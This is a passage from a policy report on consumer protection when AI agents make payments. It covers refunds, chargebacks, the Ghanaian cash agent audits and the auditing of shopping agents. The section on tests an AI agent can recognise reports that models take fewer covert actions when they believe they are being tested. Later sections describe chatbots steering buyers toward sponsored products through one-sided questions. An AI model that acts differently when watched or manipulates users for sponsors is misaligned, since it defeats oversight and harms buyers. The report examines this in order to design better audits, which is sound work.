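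Mwanaspoti's *Banks to protect disputed funds after payment errors* explains that, under the ruling, a bank still cannot return money sent by mistake without the recipient's consent. But once the bank knows about the mistake, it must take reasonable care to preserve the money, and it can't use customer confidentiality or its own procedures to excuse a delay.

Two other rulings are similar. In one, a customer had sent 50,600 shillings to the wrong till, and the High Court held that a bank must show it took all the "necessary steps in recalling the money" or bear the loss, according to Nation. COFEK (2026), a Kenyan consumer group, describes a July 2026 decision against Family Bank, which had failed to act after a customer reported that fraudsters were draining her account.

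A freeze is a reasonable compromise between the sender and the recipient. It stops a dishonest recipient from withdrawing the money during the dispute, while an honest one only has to wait a few days to use it. Someone still has to decide whom the money belongs to. Customers might also abuse the freeze by threatening to block a small trader's takings over a minor dispute. A provider could limit the freeze to the disputed amount and end it after a fixed time unless the sender produced some evidence.

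These cases are weak evidence of how often people recover their money. Kiburi was a lawyer, and he needed more than three years of litigation over $16. Uasin Gishu News' *Samson Cherargei Demands Answers on Erroneous Mobile Money Losses* reports that a Kenyan senator asked for the number of complaints about unrecovered funds since 2020, and for details of any plans to require that disputed money be frozen or held in escrow by a third party.

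### What a user can do the next morning

Many AI agents can pay in more than one way, and the payment method affects what the user can do about a mistake. PYMNTS reports that 52% of consumers want to choose the method themselves when an AI agent makes a $300 purchase.

| Payment method | What the user can do at 8 a.m. | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credit or debit card | Ask the merchant to cancel, then dispute the charge with the card issuer | The dispute has to fit the issuer's rules |
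| Instant bank transfer | Ask the bank to request the money back | The recipient may refuse or have spent it |
| Stablecoin | Ask the recipient to send it back | No bank or card network can take it back |

With a card, the merchant usually receives the money a day or more after the purchase, so a shop that hasn't shipped the goods can often cancel the charge. If the shop refuses, the cardholder can dispute the charge with the card issuer. The issuer checks whether the complaint fits one of the network's categories, such as fraud, missing goods, faulty goods or a duplicate charge, and passes it to the merchant's bank. The merchant can accept the chargeback or contest it with evidence, and the network can make the final decision. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, credit card holders have 60 days from the statement to dispute a billing error in writing. That is longer than Kenya's 15 days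 and suits an AI agent's user, who may not notice an error at once.

A poor choice by an AI agent doesn't fit these categories well. In *Could agentic AI risk more chargebacks for ecommerce businesses?*, Monica Eaton, head of the dispute company Chargebacks911, describes such purchases as a new kind of dispute: "The card wasn't stolen. The merchant didn't make a mistake." Her company sells help with chargebacks, so she has an interest in predicting more of them, but she describes the problem accurately. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes Aaron Painter, head of the identity company Nametag, who calls the situation a "refund trap" for users who have authorised an AI agent to act.

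Some users will dispute these purchases anyway, perhaps by claiming that they did not recognise the charge. This would be the card equivalent of the false M-PESA reversal. The firm Chargeback Gurus writes in Retail Today that merchants lose revenue, pay fees and see their chargeback rate rise, which can lead to penalties or restrictions on their accounts. Merchants who expect many such disputes could block AI agents, much as Kenyan traders refused mobile money.

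Bank transfers give the user less recourse. In the US, payments on the two instant networks, RTP and FedNow, are final, so the sender's bank can ask for the money back but can't take it. In Kenya, ordinary bank reversals can take a week or longer, according to TechCabal, so the recipient has time to withdraw the money. British banks must refund many victims of fraud, but that rule does not cover an ordinary mistake by an AI agent. Payment rules have so far limited this problem in the UK. Which?, a British consumer organisation, reports that fully autonomous shopping agents are not readily available there, largely because the rules require "active consent" at the point of sale.

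A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a constant value, usually one US dollar. Computers on a shared network record each transfer, and once they have confirmed it, the sender can't undo it. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens at a particular address, and have done so at the request of the police, but they don't settle disputes over purchases. Some sellers may like stablecoins because there are no chargebacks. When an AI agent makes an unattended purchase, a stablecoin gives the user the least chance of the three methods of getting the money back, unless the user and the seller agree to put it in escrow first.

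### Nonrefundable flights and unwanted boots

A payment dispute is unlikely to recover the cost of the family's flights for the wrong weekend, because the airline supplied what the AI agent ordered. But the parent may still be able to cancel. A US rule has long required airlines either to let customers cancel without penalty for 24 hours after booking or to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment, if the flight is at least a week away. It applies even to nonrefundable tickets. If the agent booked at 10 p.m. and the parent reads the airline's confirmation at 8 a.m., 14 hours remain to cancel. The rule covers bookings made directly with an airline, so the parent could lose this right if the agent used a travel website to save $20.

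After 24 hours, contract law offers a narrow chance of undoing the purchase. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains when US law lets a party escape a contract because of its own mistake. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the deal and have a material effect that harms the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have known or had reason to know about the mistake, or enforcing the deal must be grossly unfair. An airline normally has no reason to know which weekend a family wanted. The parent would have a better case if the AI agent had sent the airline the correct dates and then accepted tickets for different ones.

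Refundable tickets avoid the problem at a price. Suppose they cost $3,300 instead of $3,000. A cancellation would return the whole $3,300, so the family loses the extra $300 only if it keeps the tickets. Paying it is worthwhile only if the chance that the family will need to cancel is at least about 9%:

*break-even chance = $300/$3,300 ≈ 9%*

An AI agent that gets one booking in 1,000 wrong is far below that rate, so the risk of a mistake alone would not justify paying the higher fare. It would be cheaper for the agent to ask the parent to confirm the dates.

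A buyer can sometimes return goods that arrive exactly as ordered, but usually has no grounds to dispute the payment. Suppose the mother's AI agent buys outdoor boots for a boy who plays indoors. The boots match the listing and have no faults, so she can't dispute the payment on those grounds. Refusing the parcel may not help either, because a buyer can normally reject goods only if they differ from the order. In the US she depends mostly on the shop's returns policy. In the European Union she would usually have 14 days to cancel an online purchase without giving a reason, though she might have to pay the return postage. That right doesn't cover hotel rooms or hire cars booked for particular dates, so it would be much less useful for the family trip.

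Some purchases are hard to return because the buyer can use them immediately. According to Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya Power Has No Easy Fix for Wrong Token Purchases*, a customer who buys prepaid electricity by mistake has to download and complete a form, scan an identity document, email both to the power company and wait. Nyonzo gives the example of a Tanzanian who buys 100,000 shillings' worth of phone credit instead of 10,000. He wants companies to be able to cancel unused electricity codes and phone credit automatically and refund the money.

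He also describes how the online marketplace Kikuu pays refunds into its own wallet, from which customers can't move the money back to their mobile money accounts. An AI agent could do similar harm by accepting store credit from a shop its user doesn't want to use again. Users should be able to require that refunds go back to the original payment method.

### A period for cancelling

A cancellation period would let a user who was asleep when the AI agent paid cancel the payment after waking. The agent could place an order at 10 p.m., and the payment would become final at noon the next day unless the user cancelled it. The parent who checks at 8 a.m. would recover all $400 from the wrong car hire firm, compared with an average of $12.50 in the withdrawal example.

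The merchant would have to know that the payment was not yet final. The minibus conductor lost money because he believed a fare was his to keep and let the passenger travel. If a shop sees "cancellable until noon", it can ship the goods in the afternoon. A conductor who saw that message would refuse the passenger, so the cancellation period can't apply to anything the customer uses straight away.

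Waiting for payment would cost shops little in interest. Suppose a shop sells $10,000 of goods a day through AI agents and receives each payment one day later than before. It would always be owed an extra $10,000. At an annual interest rate of 10%, borrowing that much would cost $1,000 a year on sales of $3.65 million, or less than 3 cents for every $100. Cancelling an order before it ships is also cheaper for a shop than handling a return or fighting a chargeback.

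Lost sales could cost much more. An AI agent could book three hotels every evening and cancel two the next morning at no cost to its user, while the hotels turned other guests away. A small cancellation fee, like the one the ITU group suggested for revoking transfers, would discourage this. Sellers could also shorten the period for scarce or perishable goods, as long as the user knew about it when setting up the agent.

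Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two other organisations have proposed a broader version of this idea, called the Agentic Risk Standard. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, and the agent loses the money on a risky bet. Lichtenberg points out that nobody currently has to repay the user. The standard is a response to this gap, and Lichtenberg compares it to the escrow, insurance and clearing houses of traditional finance.

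Escrow works well when the parties can agree on a test for releasing the money, such as delivery of the right boots. The currency bet has no such test. The people who took the other side have done nothing wrong and expect to keep their winnings. A cancellation period would not work either, because users would cancel only the bets that lost. For trades like this, and for a hotel room needed tonight, the AI agent would have to ask the user before paying.

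## Audits, complaint lines and competition as checks on conduct

Refunds and reversals help only customers who know that something went wrong. Someone who pays a cash agent a small invented fee often doesn't know the official price, so they don't complain, and a provider that is liable for its cash agents pays nothing. Audits, complaint lines and competition might discourage such misconduct in the first place. Two field experiments in Ghana tested price information, complaint lines and new competitors. Both used audits only to measure the results, so they don't show whether audits deter misconduct. For the measures they did test, they provide stronger evidence than most of what exists on the other trust mechanisms, because the researchers randomly chose which communities received each measure.

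### Overcharging where providers are liable

Many developing countries make providers liable for what their cash agents do, but overcharging is still common. *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (Annan, 2023) cites IPA surveys in which 33% of consumers in Uganda and 42% in Nigeria said cash agents had overcharged them, compared with 3% in Kenya. Kenya's low figure is weak evidence that its liability rule works, because Safaricom also charges nothing for deposits and publishes its other prices, so customers can easily recognise an invented fee.

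These surveys count customers, not transactions, which makes them easy to misread. In rural Ghana, 59% of customers believed that a cash agent had overcharged them, while auditors found overcharging on 22% of transactions. Annan, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, concludes that customers thought the problem was worse than it was. But if 22% of transactions carry an extra charge, and each is independent of the others, most people who make four transactions will pay at least one:

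*1 − 0.78⁴ ≈ 63%*

So the customers may have been roughly right, but an audit is still the better measure because many of them did not know the official prices. When researchers asked, customers typically gave the correct price 42% of the time, and cash agents 80%.

### A price list, a phone number, or both

Annan's first experiment took place in 130 local markets in eastern Ghana. In late 2019 field workers visited each market three times over two months. Depending on the market, they gave customers the official prices of common transactions, a free phone number for reporting overcharging, or both. They then told the cash agent what they had told customers. The remaining markets received visits but no information.

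Annan's team trained local residents as auditors to measure the results. They carried cash, followed a script and made real transactions, including deposits and withdrawals, then recorded the charge out of sight of the shop. The final audit began in August 2020, about eight months after the last visits. Auditors went to shops they had not visited before, so that cash agents would not recognise them.

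| What customers received | Markets | Result at the final audit |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 32 | 29% of transactions overcharged |
| Official prices | 31 | 18 percentage points lower |
| Complaint number | 32 | 22 points lower |
| Both | 35 | 21 points lower |

Across the three programmes, overcharging fell by 21 percentage points, or 72%. *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (Annan, 2025), the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, reports the same result. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 38 points. The differences between the programmes are small enough to be due to chance.

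Other cash agents in the same places also improved, although field workers had not given them the information. The 2023 draft puts their improvement at 22 points, but J-PAL's *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana* puts it at 15. In an interview for VoxDev's *Mobile money in Ghana* (2025), Annan said they improved about half as much as the shops in the programme. All three sources report an improvement, so the benefit probably did spread, but its exact size is uncertain.

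Customers also used mobile money more. The value of their weekly transactions rose by about 46%, though the confidence interval runs from 1% to 91%. The share who had saved through the service in the past month rose from 62% to about 70%. According to J-PAL, the programme cost about $4 per person.

### Why honesty paid

When customers don't know the official price, they can't tell an honest shop from a dishonest one, so a shop gains no extra business by being honest. Each shopkeeper gains a little by overcharging, but overcharging makes people use mobile money less, which hurts all the shopkeepers. Once customers know the price, a shop that overcharges risks losing them.

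Annan calculates that this left the shops' mobile money earnings almost unchanged. For every 100 cedis of business, customers paid 1.70 cedis in the comparison markets and 1.10 in the others, including any overcharge. But daily business grew from about 800 cedis to 1,250:

*800 × 1.70% = 13.60 cedis; 1,250 × 1.10% = 13.75 cedis*

This calculation assumes that the shop keeps the whole fee. According to Annan's later research, the provider keeps 60% of the official fee of about 1 cedi per 100. On that split, the shop's daily earnings would fall from 8.80 cedis to 6.25, and it would earn less by being honest.

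But most of these shops also sold other things, and those sales rose by about 133 cedis a day. At the 26% profit margin Annan later found in similar village shops, that adds about 35 cedis a day in profit, far more than the income they lost from overcharging. Misconduct also fell mainly at shops with a second line of business. As Annan told VoxDev, a cash agent who gets a bad reputation can lose rice customers as well as mobile money customers.

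Annan asked 29 of the provider's managers to predict the programme's effects, and most predicted none. This may explain why the provider had not run the programme itself, even though honesty seems to have been good for business. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent misconduct, but the company may still not know what works.

The experiment covered villages in one part of Ghana, and its results might not last. Customers may stop calling a complaint number if nothing happens when they do, and shops would eventually notice. A related problem is that few shops display official prices without an incentive. *Competition for Transparency*, by Pizatella-Haswell, Gupta and Annan, describes a further trial in 175 Ghanaian communities, where shops that post their prices can win 200 cedis in a lottery. In some communities, customers who report shops that don't can win too.

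### New competitors in 136 communities

The second experiment tested competition. MTN, Ghana's dominant provider, had stopped accepting new cash agents, but Annan persuaded it and a bank, GCB, to admit some in randomly chosen communities (*Randomized Entry*, 2025). The experiment covered 136 communities, each with about 5,000 people and four or five cash agents. A third of the communities received no new cash agent, a third received one and a third received three. The new cash agents were all existing shops that had not offered mobile money before, and 170 of them began offering it.

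At the start, auditors found overcharging on more than 30% of transactions. About seven months later, established cash agents in communities with new competitors overcharged 35% less often than those in the comparison communities. The new agents overcharged 28% less often than the established agents around them.

IPA's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services* reports an overall fall in misconduct of 50%. That figure seems to apply to the newcomers, whose rate was about half that of cash agents in the comparison communities (0.65 × 0.72 ≈ 0.47). Most customers could still choose from more established shops than new ones. If every shop did the same amount of business, the average fall across a community would be about 40%.

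Competition also led shops that began to offer mobile money to raise the prices of their other goods, though competing shops cut theirs. Customers' trust in cash agents did not change, either in surveys or in a game in which they could send money to an anonymous local cash agent and hope to get some back. The suspicion researchers saw in Kibera can apparently persist even when shops behave better, so audits measure conduct better than surveys of trust do.

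The providers also accepted only shops with enough capital, a suitable building and a business permit. These shops had more to lose than many possible competitors, so opening the market to anyone might not work as well. Seven months is also short, and a new cash agent may become less careful over time.

### Registers and inspections

Kenya's regulators rely more on records than on test customers. Regulation 19 in the Kenya Gazette requires a provider to record the address and phone number of every outlet and who is in charge of it. The central bank can demand these records and may put some of the information in a public register. Regulation 20 requires providers to check shops before hiring them, and Regulation 33 lets the central bank inspect shops and examine a provider's books at any time.

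These checks are weakest after a provider drops a dishonest shop. Each provider keeps its own list of the shops it has suspended or dismissed, and Regulation 19 doesn't require providers to share these lists, even though a shop may work for several providers at once. A shop that Safaricom dismissed for theft could apply to Airtel, which might never learn the reason unless the central bank passed it on.

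Inspection also reaches few shops. If the central bank had 100 inspectors who each visited ten shops a day for 250 days a year, they would need about two and a half years to visit Kenya's 600,000 cash agents once. They could check whether a shop displayed its prices, but not what the clerk had charged an hour earlier. Auditors posing as customers can find out what a clerk charges by making a transaction themselves.

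### What identification proves about an AI agent

Payment companies are building something like a register for AI agents through "know your agent" schemes such as Visa's. Wagman wants these schemes to cover whether an agent used its authority as the user intended, as well as whose agent it is and what it may do.

| Scheme | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya's records of cash agents | Who runs the shop, and whether that provider has dropped it | What the clerk charges |
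| Visa's identity check | Which AI agent is asking to pay, and for which customer | Whether the purchase suits the customer |
| American Express registration | That the AI agent uses the company's tools | Whether a seller paid to influence the choice |
| Signed mandates | Which conditions the user approved | Whether the AI agent understood the request |

These checks would stop an impostor, the equivalent of a fake M-PESA shop, but a correctly identified agent could still cause all five failures on the family trip.

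An AI agent's behaviour can also change while its identity stays the same. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that one Google model switched from favouring products at the bottom of a page to favouring those at the top when it was updated from a preview to the official release in 2025. A useful register would therefore list the model's version and the date of each change, and test results for an old version should not count for a new one. The register should also name the people responsible, as Kenya's does. Otherwise a company whose agent had lost its registration could return with the same software under another name.

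If Safaricom suspends one shop, its customers can walk to another, but suspending a popular AI agent would cut off millions of people at once, some of them halfway through booking a trip. Regulators might hesitate to do that, so they would need smaller penalties, such as lowering the agent's spending limit or requiring users to approve every purchase until the company had fixed the fault.

### Whose reputation suffers

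A shopkeeper in Ghana who overcharges may lose customers the next day. An AI model has no business to lose, so a bad reputation can only hurt the company behind it. The risk of that harm may be enough to keep the model's conduct in check, because the company controls the model.

The same control creates a danger that a village shop does not pose. Suppose an AI agent makes a million purchases a day, and a faulty update raises its error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Daily errors would rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and if each cost $300, the extra losses would be $2.7 million a day. Reputation works too slowly to prevent these losses. If the company first gave the update to 1% of its users, the agent would make about 100 errors a day for those users while the company looked for problems.

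The Ghanaian programme is also hard to copy because it told customers the official price of a withdrawal, and a family holiday has no official price. The nearest equivalent would be to show users an independent price for the same item. This would work for a particular model of football boot and perhaps for the insurance, where the parent would see $300 beside $180. It would help less with the hotel, because the parent would have to compare location and quality as well as price. A complaint line run by a regulator could still reveal patterns that no single user could see, such as hundreds of complaints about the same insurer.

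New competitors improved cash agents' behaviour where customers could easily walk to another shop. Switching AI agents may be harder for someone who has connected an email account, saved a card and taught the software their preferences. Competing AI agents may also use the same underlying model, so a user who switches might encounter the same errors.

### How many test purchases are enough

Regulators could audit AI agents much as Annan's team audited shops, by posing as customers. If a fraction *p* of transactions go wrong and each is independent of the others, the chance that *n* tests find at least one problem is:

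*chance of finding a problem = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Share of transactions that go wrong | Tests | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 22%, as in Ghana | 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 95% |

Ten visits would usually expose overcharging at the Ghanaian rate, but ten test purchases would almost certainly miss an error that an AI agent makes once in 1,000 purchases. Running 3,000 purchases would probably reveal it, and testers can do that cheaply with simulated shops and payments. The results would also apply to every user of that version of the agent, whereas an audit of one shop shows little about other shops nearby.

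Comparing two good agents takes far more tests than finding a single error. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 47,000 purchases by each agent. An AI company could simulate that many purchases, but a consumer group buying real goods could not make them.

The assumption that transactions are independent also matters. Suppose 22% of shops cheated every customer and the rest were honest. Ten visits to the same shop would find overcharging only 22% of the time, no better than one visit. Errors by AI agents can cluster similarly. An agent that handles dates correctly except when a trip crosses midnight would pass 3,000 tests of buying football boots. Testers should therefore vary the purchases as much as possible.

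Audits should also vary who appears to be buying. In another of Annan's studies, which he described to VoxDev, cash agents overcharged female auditors more often than male ones, and female cash agents did so most. An audit that used only men would have missed much of the problem. An AI agent that recommends more expensive products to users it classifies as rich or less careful could likewise pass a test that used only one kind of user.

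### Tests that an AI agent can recognise

Annan moved auditors to new shops because a clerk who recognised an auditor might charge the correct fee just for that visit. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly ran software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. An AI company could write similar software, but a model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

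In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that models were less likely to take covert actions in safety tests when they believed someone was testing them. Good results in an obvious test are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and a simulated shop with eight products and invented brands might be easy to recognise as a test. The research was not about shopping, so it doesn't show that an AI agent would choose different insurance in a test.

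The best precaution is to make some tests indistinguishable from normal use. Auditors could open ordinary accounts, use real cards and buy from real shops, then return the goods. They could also compare the results with a random sample of users' own purchases, if users agreed. An agent that made one error in 1,000 simulated purchases and one in 100 real ones would have failed, whether it had recognised the tests or the simulation had been too easy. Real purchases cost more, so auditors could use simulations to search for rare errors and fewer real purchases to check that the simulations were realistic.

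### How AI shopping agents choose

Allouah and colleagues built a simulated shop to see what influences an AI agent's choice of product. The shop showed eight products in two rows of four, and the researchers randomly changed their positions, prices, ratings and labels. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. AI companies have since released much stronger models, so the study's exact figures are less useful than the kinds of influence it found.

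A product's position on the page affected whether all three models bought it, but the positions that increased purchases differed between models. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made a purchase about five times as likely. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effect, which also remained when a plain list of data replaced the web page.

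Labels also affected the models' choices. If a product had a 10% chance of being selected, a "Sponsored" label lowered that chance to 8–9%, while an "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised it to 20–43%, depending on the model. A shop that sold the "Overall Pick" label to the highest bidder could therefore steer these models far more effectively than an advertiser who disclosed the payment.

Sellers could also influence the models by rewriting their product descriptions. The researchers asked another AI model to improve one product's description without inventing features, which raised the product's share of purchases by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one phone case gained almost 24 points. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) added biasing phrases to worse options and found that these could lead even highly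 capable models to pass over the best one.

Some of these effects would be hard to blame on anyone. A seller does nothing wrong by writing a clearer description, and a shop has to put something in the top row. But the AI company can measure its model's preference for the top row and correct for it, for example by shuffling the products and having the model choose several times. The user can't do this and would probably never know that position had influenced the choice.

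### Advertising that reaches the agent first

The tools an AI agent uses can also contain advertisements. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for sending requests and receiving results. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 publicly accessible MCP connections and found evidence of advertising on 0.57% of them. The practice was rare in late 2026, at least among tools that did not require a login.

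Only 9.3% of the advertisements they did find carried an explicit sponsored label, and about 65% of the links hid their destination. Asking about the same subject with an intention to buy brought up substantially different advertisements, but each tool's labelling stayed the same. Sellers might prefer unlabelled advertisements because, in the experiments with the simulated shop, a "Sponsored" label made the models slightly less likely to choose a product.

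US and EU disclosure rules assume that a person sees an advertisement and its label together. When someone uses an AI agent, the model receives them first and may not pass either on to the user. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each paid result carry a standard note stating the advertiser, why the result was selected and where its link leads. The user's app would display the note regardless of what the model wrote. They would build the note into MCP itself because the companies that run the tools insert at least half of the advertisements, so rules that covered only advertising networks would miss many of them.

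Disclosure may not protect users even when they see it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61% did, and fewer than a quarter of that group noticed any bias. With a warning and clear "Sponsored" labels, the share choosing a sponsored book through the chatbot was 56%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

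The harm to these readers is less clear than the influence. Most of those who had chosen to keep their book over a $1 payment still wanted it after learning which books were sponsored. The harm is clearer with an overpriced insurance policy, because the buyer would save money by choosing an equivalent one. The experiment is most relevant to purchases the user must approve, because an AI agent that recommends the insurer's policy can also write a persuasive case for it.

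A sponsor's influence can begin earlier, with the questions an assistant asks. If the assistant asks only whether comfort matters more than battery life, a buyer who cares most about sound may truthfully answer "comfort" and receive the sponsor's comfortable headphones. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with one AI model that questioned a simulated shopper and a separate recommender that chose a product without knowing who the sponsor was. Instructing the first model to ask one-sided questions raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's interest but told the model to stay helpful, did not change the share.

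Li's test used only 40 invented cases, and the harmful version had explicit instructions to mislead. The test shows that this kind of steering is possible but doesn't show that companies do it. Still, an auditor who looked only at the final choice would have found it consistent with the shopper's answers.

### What a duty of loyalty would require

Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty that would hold AI companies to enforceable standards for whose interests their agents serve. The duty is modeled on financial regulation, which uses disclosure and best-interest rules to address similar conflicts of interest for brokers and advisers. Wagman also wants rules on how companies disclose paid influence, and independent checks on whether an agent followed its user's mandate.

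In the case of the family's insurance, disclosure alone would tell the parent that the insurer had paid a commission on the $300 policy. A duty of loyalty could also make the AI company repay the parent the $120 difference between that policy and the $180 one, unless the company could explain why the more expensive policy suited the family better.

The parent could rarely prove disloyalty from one purchase, because an honest agent might also have picked the more expensive policy. Auditors could test for it by giving the agent the same requests twice, once with the insurer paying commission and once without. If the agent chose that insurer 30% of the time without commission and 50% with it, about 90 requests under each condition would give auditors an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Auditors can therefore find steady favouritism much more easily than a rare error, even though individual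 users are less likely to notice the favouritism.

Such tests would need access to the AI company's systems, so that auditors could switch the commission on and off and change nothing else. They should cover the whole conversation, including the agent's questions, to catch the kind of steering Li describes. Auditors would also need to know which merchants pay the company, and how much. Kenya's central bank can already examine a mobile money provider's books at any time, and a similar power over AI companies would probably reveal more about divided loyalty than any product label. If an insurer's payments appeared in the accounts but not on users' receipts, the regulator would know to test purchases from that insurer first.
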